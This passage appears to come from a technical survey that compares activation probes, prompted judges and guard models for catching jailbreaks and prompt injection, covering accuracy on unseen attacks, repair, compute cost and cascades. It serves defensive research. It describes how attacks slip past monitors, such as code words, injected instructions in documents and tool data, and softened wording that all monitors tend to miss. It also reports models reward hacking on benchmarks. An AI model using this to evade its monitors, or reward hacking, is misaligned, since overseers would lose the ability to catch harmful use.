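- The **suffix probe** read the activation after an added question about biological harm. It did about as well as the moving-average probe.

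The mean and moving-average probes get their weights from the same training, so the gap between them again comes from pooling. The moving average looks like a clear improvement here, unlike in Kramár and colleagues' tests, though the harmless test prompts were different.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier. On data like its training data, its errors were similar to those of much smaller models. On the new attacks, it slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the guarded model's size. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have ranked it far too low. The retrained layer starts from the same kind of activations as a linear probe, though it is not one itself. The researchers think it generalised so well because it builds on a larger model.

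The comparison may still be biased towards the probes, because the red-teamers had been working to get past fine-tuned language models, and the separate classifiers in this test are also fine-tuned language models. Attacks that beat one such classifier may be more likely to beat another, as in the example of classifiers A and B. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that the probes could be relatively weaker under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is using.

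The later study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers who sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and had not contributed to the training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the reply.

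The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. That was better than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as good as the larger one, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the fine-tuned classifiers did, although all three had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Ordinary conversations contain little advanced chemistry or biology, so a threshold set on them does not limit false alarms on scientists' questions.

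New red-teamers may use attacks that the training data already covers, because two people working on the same task can think of the same trick. The test therefore shows that the probe did not depend on the habits of particular attackers, which is a weaker result than catching a style of attack absent from training.

Neither study provides much evidence about small training sets. The first probe was trained on 70,000 prompts. The second was trained on about a quarter of Anthropic's full set of training exchanges, with labels from a classifier that the researchers had already fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Adding more of the set did not improve the probe, but the paper does not show at what size the improvement stopped. A set of 70,000 prompts can also include many transformations in many combinations, while a balanced set of 32 has only 16 harmful prompts, enough for one example of each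 of 16 transformations.

### Leaving out one attack at a time

A more direct test is to train a probe on several attack methods and evaluate it on one left out of training. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts that covered 35 methods. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on five open models to predict from the prompt whether an attempt would succeed.

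When the test attempts used methods from the training data, accuracy was above 80% on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which all the probes transferred better.

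Of these studies, this one comes closest to a small-sample test. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most successful method worked on only 14% of prompts. With 300 harmful prompts per method, each method had at most 42 successes, and most had far fewer. A probe for that model therefore learned from at most a few hundred successful attempts.

Kirch and colleagues' labels record whether the model complied, so the results do not show that a harm probe would fail in the same way. Every prompt in the collection asks for something harmful, and a perfect harm probe would classify them all as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' finding suggests that detecting harm and predicting compliance rely on different information. Different attacks may therefore overcome refusal in different ways while leaving the harm just as detectable. The Mistral exception fits this explanation, since a model without safety training has less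 refusal behaviour for attacks to overcome.

Fomin left whole datasets out of training, and the results for each kind of attack differ greatly from the average. The table compares linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard and with the same Llama model prompted as a judge. The probes used a strict threshold of 0.9, which brought their false positive rate close to those of the other two.

| Kind of text | Caught by Llama Guard | Caught by the prompted judge | Caught by the probe |
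|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in an agent's tool data | Not tested | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless texts (wrongly flagged) | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The probe tied with the judge on jailbreaks and led by a wide margin on the last three kinds of attack. A hidden instruction to forward an email may contain nothing harmful, so Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, is unlikely to flag it. The judge's prompt contributed a lot to its poor result on documents. With the best usable prompt of the four that Fomin tried, the judge caught 46% of the hidden instructions, while the probe caught 68% at the same false positive rate of 3.5%.

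The training data for these probes still included other attacks of the same broad kind, because only one dataset was held out at a time, and it contained tens of thousands of texts. A result on one model also may not hold for another. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in the tool-data collection, while a probe on Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Transfer should be easier when attacks have an effect in common. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a linear probe for prompt injection that reads the model's attention in place of its activations. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. For each of the model's many attention components, the probe receives the ratio

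attention to the developer's instructions / (attention to the instructions + attention to the outside data)

If a component gives 0.3 of its attention to the instructions and 0.1 to a retrieved document, the instructions' share of the combined attention is 0.75. If a command in the document changes those figures to 0.1 and 0.3, the share falls to 0.25. Any injection that works has to compete with the developer's instructions, whatever its wording. Qin and colleagues report near-perfect detection of injections across four tasks and six open models. That accuracy alone does not show that a probe would catch a type of injection missing from its training data. A request for harmful information may not leave a comparable trace, so the method may not extend to jailbreaks.

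### Repairing a classifier from one example

Every classifier misses some new attacks, so how quickly it can be repaired also matters. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging defences by how well they block a new attack after seeing a few examples of it. Its benchmark has six attack strategies, including encoded requests and gradual escalation over several turns. Each strategy has training examples, a test set of the same kind, and a second test set with an altered version of the strategy.

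One study compared five ways to repair systems in which Llama Guard 2 screened prompts for a language model. In all five, another model, Llama-3.1-70B, first wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each attack, using the same technique to make other harmful requests.

| Repair | What changes | Result on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Llama Guard 2 trains on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Best of the five |
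| Guard with examples | The five most similar attacks go into the guard's prompt | Holds up better than the two repairs below |
| Embedding classifier | Logistic regression on a numerical summary of each prompt from a separate model | Loses much of its effect |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Loses much of its effect |
| Added instruction | A language model writes text to append to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original attacks |

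With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of the original attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered attacks by more than 15. The embedding classifier is the closest of the five to a linear probe, because both fit a weighted sum to numbers from a language model. It did not use the guarded model's activations, so a real probe might do better or worse. Still, the embedding classifier was weak on altered attacks despite learning from the same examples as the guard, so a probe may be weak on them too.

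The headline figure of "one example" also leaves out most of the data. The repaired guard started with Llama Guard 2's original training, then learned from up to 1,000 imitations per attack strategy and from ordinary prompts from WildChat. When the researchers repeated the observed attack instead of using imitations, the average attack success rate was about 12%, compared with 1.3% with all the imitations. The embedding classifier gained less, with the attack success rate roughly halving.

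The fine-tuned guard may also raise more false alarms on other data. Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged, but they measured that rate on WildChat, the source of its harmless training prompts. They note that some of its apparent precision may come from having learned the characteristics of WildChat prompts.

Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds a detector for prompts unlike those the guard has seen, and updates the guard on them. It took 2 to 38 updates (median 2) to reach its best defence rate, and its performance during the updates varied by only 0.4% either way. Stability matters because a model fine-tuned on new attacks can forget how to handle old ones.

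*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that was updated six times in live use. Software monitored the traffic for failures, and each confirmed failure triggered an update. The study covers three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harm that the guard had not addressed. It also points out that most public benchmarks are fixed, so a guard can keep a high score while missing attacks that appeared after the benchmark was made.

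*GuardrailAgent* (2026) expands the material its classifier can look up by searching for newly published jailbreak datasets and research papers. It extracts examples from the datasets and summarises each paper as a description of an attack strategy. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, which is a sensible guide to quality but a poor way to find very recent attacks. It also cannot find unpublished attacks this way.

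### New labels or a new instruction

A developer can repair a prompted judge by adding a few sentences to its instructions, once someone understands the attack well enough to describe it. Repairing a probe takes examples of the attack. The developer runs them through the guarded model to get activations, then fits new weights and usually sets a new threshold. Fomin reports that fitting a logistic regression to about 100,000 texts takes minutes once the activations are available. Finding or generating good examples takes longer, and a developer repairing a guard model also has to fine-tune it.

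One new example has little effect on a probe that already has 8,000, because it adds a single term to the total error that training minimises. The developer can give it more weight or generate imitations of it. If the attack has its own direction in the activations, there is a further difficulty, since a linear probe has only one direction with which to catch everything. Suppose k attacks each lie 3 standard deviations from harmless text, in directions at right angles to one another. The best single direction that treats them equally separates each from harmless text by only 3/√k standard deviations:

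| Attack styles at right angles | Separation for each | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.81 |

Real attacks overlap more than this. For six styles with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair, the AUROC would be 0.91. Alternatively, the developer could keep the old probe and train another for each new style. Six probes that each flag 1% of harmless traffic could together flag up to 6%, so each one would need a stricter threshold.

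A judge has no such limit on how many attacks its instructions can describe, but a new sentence can change its verdicts on texts unrelated to the attack, as Fomin's security-analyst prompt did with harmless emails. A new instruction or probe therefore needs to be tested on harmless traffic before deployment, with a test set large enough to satisfy the rule of three. A developer who keeps such a set ready can run the test the same day.

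None of these studies compares how long it takes to repair a judge and a probe against the same attack. A judge is probably faster to repair when the attack is easy to describe, such as a particular cipher, while a probe may be faster when there are plenty of examples but nobody can say what they have in common.

Both repairs can begin only after a first attack has succeeded and someone has noticed it. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can find harmful replies after the model has sent them. They conclude that rapid repair suits harms that build up over many exchanges but may not be enough where a single reply could do serious damage.

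## What each classifier costs to run and maintain

A developer pays to run a classifier on each message, and to update it whenever the policy, the traffic or the guarded model changes. Probes are far cheaper to run than prompted judges if the guarded model's activations are available. Maintenance costs are harder to compare because most of them are for people's time.

### Operations per token

For each weight, a linear probe does one multiplication and one addition, so a probe that reads every layer needs

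operations per token ≈ 2 × layers × width

where the width is the length of one layer's activation. A language model also uses each of its parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so reading a token costs it about 2 × parameters.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* works this out for an all-layer probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

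A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe. The guarded model uses about 54 billion per token, so the separate classifier adds 15% to the computation and the probe adds 0.0007%.

A probe on a single layer needs even less computation. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B needs about 760,000 times as many extra operations as their rolling probe. The formula gives a similar ratio of roughly 800,000, since a probe with about 5,000 weights needs 10,000 operations and the guard needs 8 billion.

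The estimate of 2 × parameters leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. On very long prompts, running a separate model takes more compute than this estimate.

### When the activations are not already there

These ratios include only the probe's own computation. They apply when the guarded model is already running and the developer can read its activations. A company whose chatbot calls a closed model would also have to pay to run the same text through an open model in order to use a probe.

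Suppose the company copies Guan and colleagues' probe, which reads layer 48 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. It can stop the model at that layer, but running three quarters of the layers still takes about 48 billion operations per token, six times as many as a 4-billion-parameter guard. The guard was also more accurate on complete replies, so the probe has no advantage in this case.

Sawtell and colleagues' probe runs on a smaller model, reading the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. It needs at most about half a billion operations per token, a sixteenth of what the guard needs. The reduction comes from using a small model and stopping at its middle layer rather than from reusing computation. A developer could get a similar reduction by using a small guard.

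### The cost of the designs Anthropic compared

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put rough costs on the classifiers in their bioweapons study, as a share of the guarded model's computation:

| Classifier | Added computation |
|---|---|
| Mean or moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6% |
| Second-smallest separate classifier | 2% |
| Suffix probe | 3% |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) |
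| Medium separate classifier | 9% |
| Large separate classifier | 25% |

The true figures for the entries marked as illustrative depend on details of Claude's design that Anthropic keeps confidential. The 0.1% given for a probe seems too high, which favors the other classifiers in the comparison. On Gemma 3 27B, 0.1% would be 54 million operations per token, more than 140 times as many as an all-layer probe uses.

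The suffix probe takes 30 times as much compute as the other probes, although its weighted sum is no more complicated, because the guarded model has to process the added question. Adding 30 tokens to a 1,000-token prompt would give the model 3% more tokens to process.

The 25% at the bottom of the table is close to what a company might pay in practice. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the same figure for using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers added 23%. That system checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it by splitting a request into pieces or by having the model use code words. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives an example in which the prompt uses "food flavorings" to mean chemical reagents, so the reply looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the reply.

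Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests by human attackers, but it cost 50% more to run because a model the size of Haiku now had to read the replies as well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later reduced the cost by putting a probe in front of the expensive classifier.

### Delay

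A classifier's running cost does not by itself determine how long the user waits. A plain probe's score for a prompt is ready as soon as the guarded model has read the prompt. A separate classifier can run at the same time on other hardware, and if it is much smaller than the guarded model, it will normally finish first. The suffix probe and the retrained last layer can delay the first word of the reply because both need the guarded model to process extra tokens before it starts to answer.

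When checking a reply in progress, a probe scores each token as the model produces it. A separate classifier has to wait for each token and then process it, so its score comes at least one step later.

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is the slowest option, because a model can read thousands of tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time. At 100 tokens per second, 500 tokens of reasoning take five seconds. That delay is acceptable for a nightly review but probably too long for a chatbot that holds back its reply until the check is complete.

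### Asking the model that has just answered

A large model used as a judge has to process all the text a second time, which is the usual objection to using one. If the judge is as big as the model it guards, this roughly doubles the cost of the service. Anthropic now avoids most of the added cost.

While a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in a KV cache and uses them to process later tokens. As long as the cache is in memory, the model can answer another question about the conversation without processing the whole conversation again.

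*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic uses that appends a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

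At a 1% false positive rate on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that the method adds less than 2% to the computation on real traffic and uses about 10 output tokens. Ten tokens are too few for a sentence of explanation, so Claude presumably writes one only in some cases.

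The operation counts for Gemma 3 27B show why the cache matters so much. Suppose a user's document and the model's reply total 5,000 tokens, and the safety question and verdict add another 60.

| Method | Operations | Share of the guarded model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer probe | 1.9 billion | 0.0007% |
| Same model as judge, using the cache | 3.2 trillion | 1.2% |
| Separate guard with 4 billion parameters | 40 trillion | 15% |
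| Same model as judge, rereading everything | 273 trillion | 101% |

With the cache, the largest judge costs less than a tenth as much as the small guard. It still costs about 1,700 times as much as the probe, but both are small shares of the total bill, and a developer may well accept spending 1.2% of that bill on a more accurate verdict. A suffix probe has almost no cost advantage over the judge, because it needs the added question too.

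The saving is larger for longer exchanges. Sixty extra tokens add 1.2% to a 5,000-token turn but 20% to a 300-token one, and Anthropic asks for an assessment after every reply. The saving also depends on keeping the instruction short. A model can reuse its cache only for text that comes before the new tokens, so it has to process a policy placed after the conversation again each time. A 2,000-token policy would add 40% to the 5,000-token turn.

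Anthropic can use a short instruction because it trains Claude on the policy beforehand. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and wrote example assessments. Claude learned to reproduce them, then practised in simulated conversations, where it earned rewards for assessments that matched the stronger model's. Self-assessment therefore still relies on labels. The stronger model supplied them, so Claude will tend to miss whatever that model misses.

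Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had considered training the guarded model to classify conversations itself, but noted that this could affect the model's other behaviour and complicates both training and later fixes. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic addressed the first problem by training Claude only on the words of the assessment in the first stage, so that it did not learn to imitate the harmful requests or its own replies to them.

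The cached verdict also arrives too late to stop a reply midway. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can reword the prompt and try again. Anthropic instead collects the flags silently, groups them by customer each night and passes the worst accounts to its safety team. One review found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Cached judging, even at a low price, therefore doesn't replace a probe that runs during the reply.

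### Monitoring agents

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, make the cost of rereading much worse. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to its record, and a judge checks the whole record after every step. Without a cache, the judge reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

although the record is only 100,000 tokens long. At an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens, that is $1.01 per task. A probe, or a judge that keeps its own cache, processes each token of the record once. For the judge this comes to about two cents, plus the repeated question.

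Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) argues that judges can't be used to detect reward hacking because there is too much to check. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. A model reward hacks when it earns a good score by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, without doing the task as intended. Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on which of three open models and three benchmarks it tested. It also says that its probes, which build on a direction found from simple synthetic code examples, caught cases that judges missed when reading the models' written reasoning.

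Whether a prompted judge is too expensive depends on the length of the transcripts, the judge's price and how often it has to reread them. Goodfire calls a second language model "slow and prohibitively expensive" and points to an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, those transcripts would total 962 billion tokens, which a small judge priced at $0.20 per million could read once for about $192,000. A large AI company could easily afford that. At 100,000 tokens each, the cost would be $9.6 million, and Goodfire notes that transcripts can run to millions of tokens.

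That price is falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists classification among the uses of the new small model, which costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also halved the price of reusing cached text with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Customers who can't see a closed model's activations can therefore still get part of the saving from cached judging.

### Upkeep

Labelling 20,000 examples by hand takes weeks, but training a guard on them takes little computation. Training a model on a token takes about three times as many operations as running it on that token. Fine-tuning a guard on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens therefore takes about as much computation as running it on 30 million tokens, or 6,000 conversations of 5,000 tokens. A busy service may handle that many conversations in minutes.

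Probes, unlike prompted judges, also need storage for activations. In a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, the activations for one token take up 377 kilobytes at two bytes per number. If the 70,000 training prompts in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' study averaged 500 tokens, storing every activation from a model of this size would take about 13 terabytes. Keeping only the average over each prompt, as they did for their mean and moving-average probes, reduces this to 26 gigabytes for all layers, or 0.6 gigabytes for one. However, a developer who keeps only averages can't later use them to train a probe with attention pooling.

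After that, the cost depends on what changes:

| Change | Linear probe | Prompted judge | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the guarded model | Recompute activations, refit, reset the threshold | Recheck the threshold | Recheck the threshold |
| New policy | Relabel the affected examples and refit | Rewrite the instructions and retest | Relabel the affected examples and fine-tune again |
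| Supplier retires the judge's model | No effect | Retest the prompt on another model and reset the threshold | No effect if the developer holds the weights |

The first row matters a lot for probes when companies replace their models every few months. If the classifier checks prompts, the developer can reuse the old labelled prompts, and running 70,000 of them through the new model takes little computation. If it checks replies, the developer should collect replies from the new model and label at least some of them, since probes can lose accuracy on replies written by another model. Replacing the model is an even bigger problem for self-assessment, because Anthropic has to train it into each new Claude.

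A judge is easier to update than a probe when the policy changes, because relabelling a probe's training data means finding every example the change affects. Self-assessment may fall between the two. 凤凰网 reports an experiment in which Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and Claude's recall on the missing category hardly fell. If that holds for other harms, self-assessment needs fewer new labels for a new category than a probe does.

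### When a probe pays for its labels

Whether a probe is worth building depends mainly on traffic. Suppose a developer already uses a small judge and is thinking of replacing it with a probe. All the prices here are invented:

- **Judge:** 2,000 tokens of conversation and 500 of instructions, at $0.20 per million tokens, or $0.0005 per conversation.
- **Labels:** 2,000 training examples at $2 each, or $4,000. Both methods need examples for setting a threshold, so those cancel out.
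- **Engineering:** $16,000 to read activations from the live system and test the probe.

The probe's running cost is too small to matter. If the judge has 4 billion parameters and each operation costs the same, an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B could check a million conversations for about two cents. The probe has then paid for its labels after

$4,000 / $0.0005 = 8 million conversations

and for labels and engineering together after 40 million.

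| Conversations per day | Judge's cost per day | Days to repay the labels | Days to repay labels and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.50 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | $5 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | $50 | 80 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | 8 | 40 |

At a million conversations a day, the probe is an easy choice on these numbers. At 10,000 a day, it takes eleven years to recover its full cost, and the developer will have replaced the guarded model many times by then. If the developer replaces the model twice a year, and refitting and testing the probe costs $5,000 each time, the probe has to save $10,000 a year to cover its upkeep. That takes about 55,000 conversations a day, and at lower volumes the probe never pays for itself.

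The time needed to repay the cost of labeling depends heavily on prices. If biologists have to label the examples at $50 each, the labels cost $100,000 and take 200 days to repay at the highest volume, compared with 8 days for ordinary labels. If the judge costs 75% less, every repayment period in the table is four times as long. If the developer runs the guarded model and can get a cached verdict from it, the 60 extra tokens require about a sixth as many operations as the small judge, and the labels take 49 days to repay at a million conversations a day.

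Errors can cost more than running and maintaining a classifier. Suppose a person reviews every flag, at $1 each. At a million conversations a day, the probe saves $500 compared with the judge, but 500 extra false alarms, a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate, would cancel that saving. At the 1% target, the false positive rates of Guan and colleagues' rolling probe and fine-tuned monitor differed by 6.6 points, which would add about 66,000 reviews a day.

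## Probes and language models used together

A developer can run a cheap probe on every conversation and pay for a judge only when the probe's score leaves room for doubt. This arrangement is a cascade, and in the general form that Kramár and colleagues use, it has two thresholds:

| Probe's score | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | The system clears it as harmless |
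| Between the thresholds | The system refers it to the judge and adopts the judge's verdict |
| At or above the upper threshold | The system flags it as harmful |

The expected cost per conversation is

cost = probe's cost + share referred × judge's cost

At $0.0005 per conversation, the hypothetical judge from the last section would cost $500 a day to run on a million daily conversations. A cascade that refers 5% of them to the judge would cost about $25 a day.

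The formula matches the compute use of two cascades built by Anthropic. The first cascade used two fine-tuned classifiers. Its first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and referred about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the total is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The later cascade used a probe in the first stage and referred 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers the total to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same 77% and eightfold reduction.

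### Why a combination can beat both parts

A cascade can make fewer errors than its judge, even though it usually ignores the judge. In this invented example, a probe and a judge each classify 1,000 texts:

| Texts | Number | Probe's errors | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's score is very low or very high | 900 | 9 | 18 |
| Probe's score is in between | 100 | 30 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 39 | 30 |

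The cascade uses the probe's verdicts for the texts in the first row and the judge's for those in the second, so it makes 9 + 12 = 21 errors. It beats the judge only because the probe makes fewer errors on the first-row texts. If the judge made 5 errors in the first row, it would make 17 in total, and the cascade would use less compute than the judge but be less accurate.

Averaging the two scores on referred texts is a separate source of accuracy. Suppose each score separates harmful from harmless texts by 2 standard deviations, and the errors in the two scores have a correlation of r. On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the average separates the texts by

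2 × √(2 / (1 + r))

| Correlation of errors | AUROC of the average | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 0.98 | 69% |

Averaging the probe's and judge's scores saves no money, since the developer has already paid for the judge's score. It also can't make up for sending the wrong texts to the judge. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that averaging halves the damage when the judge is wrong and the probe was right, but also halves the benefit when the judge is right and the probe was wrong.

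### Referring the cases nearest the median

McKenzie and colleagues tested a cascade on their high-stakes data. They ranked all the texts by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged its scores with the probe's. With a budget of 10%, for example, the language model scores the texts between the 45th and 55th percentiles. They chose the median because their probes were too poorly calibrated for a score of 0.5 to mark the point of greatest doubt.

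The cascade typically used a third to a half as much compute as running the language model on every text, for the same performance. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judged only the 40% of texts where the probe was least certain and the probe handled the rest, the combination performed as well as Llama-3.1-8B did alone on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B to the probe also improved performance, even though that model was worse than the probe by itself. However, no cascade beat the strongest judge, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, and a prompted Gemma-3-1B was so weak that adding it to the probe made performance worse.

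McKenzie and colleagues also tried referring the texts with the highest or lowest probe scores to the language model, and tried using the maximum of the two scores or only the language model's score. Referring the texts nearest the median probe score and averaging the two scores worked most consistently. But half of their test texts were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the classes. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the conversations near the median are ordinary harmless ones, and this rule would send those to the judge. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using it in a deployed system.

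### Referring 8% of cases to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues chose their two thresholds separately. Their method starts by referring every prompt to the judge, then returns prompts to the probe from the bottom and top of the ranking. Each step chooses the end that adds the least error per judge call avoided. The range of scores sent to the judge can therefore be lopsided, which suits a measure that weights false alarms and missed attacks differently.

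On a weighted measure of error, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. A cascade that ran the probe first and referred about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. The gain must come from which prompts were referred, because referring a random 8% would give about 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59%. Referring more prompts than the best share increased the error, which would happen if Flash made more mistakes than the probe on the clear cases. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

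The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cascade's lead over Flash may be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues also picked the best point on the curve using test results, which slightly favours the cascade.

The cascade's saving is clearer than its gain in accuracy, but the size of the saving is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues put the cascade's cost at roughly 1/50 of Flash's. By the formula, it should be about 1/12 if 8% of prompts are referred to Flash and all prompts are equally long. An appendix gives the share referred as about 3%, which would bring the cost to about 1/33. One possible explanation for the remaining gap is that the probe classifies most of the very long test prompts without Flash, so the prompts that reach Flash are shorter than average.

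### The system Anthropic deployed

Anthropic's production system has only a lower threshold. The probe never blocks anything by itself. When its score passes the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75.

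The near-equal weights fit Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' results on their red-team attacks, where the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. A weighted average of the two stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a weighted average of two fine-tuned classifiers. The probe also ranked the attacks less like the Haiku classifier than the other fine-tuned classifier did, which suggests that the probe's errors were more independent of the Haiku classifier's. The researchers tuned each pair's weights on the test attacks, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the tuning explains little of that pair's result.

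For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those referrals, so the full system flagged only 0.05% of traffic. Using the probe alone to block exchanges at the same threshold would have been unworkable, because it would have blocked about 5.5% of traffic.

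Anthropic also paid red-teamers up to $35,000 to get past its classifiers with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares four generations of the system:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
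|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one vulnerability they found took 30 hours. Nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

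Finding only one vulnerability in the last system doesn't show that it is the most robust. At the rate of the cascade above it, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before the last two campaigns. The results do show that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute needed, with no sign of lost robustness. A bounty programme can also miss attacks. Experts working outside it used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers.

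Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 0.38% in its original paper on the method. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table. Two of the earlier systems refused less traffic than the new one.

### Requests that all the monitors miss

Combining classifiers helps when they make different errors, but they don't always. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing what it asked for. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form.

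Karne ran seven monitors on these requests: four guards, two probes, and a classifier that compares activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. With thresholds set for 1% false positives on ordinary prompts, the best monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests, and the linear probe missed 270. In 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors, both missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

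Combining probes and language models barely helped. Flagging a request when either of two monitors flagged it cut misses to 108 for the best pair but raised false positives to 1.8%. At that false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. With false positives held at 1%, no such pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Averaging two monitors' scores beat it for one of the 21 pairs, which had 133 misses, while stacking all seven monitors gave 184.

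Soft wording seems to lower both the harm signal in Gemma's activations and the guards' scores. The requests that Gemma answers therefore tend to be the ones that a probe on its activations scores as harmless.

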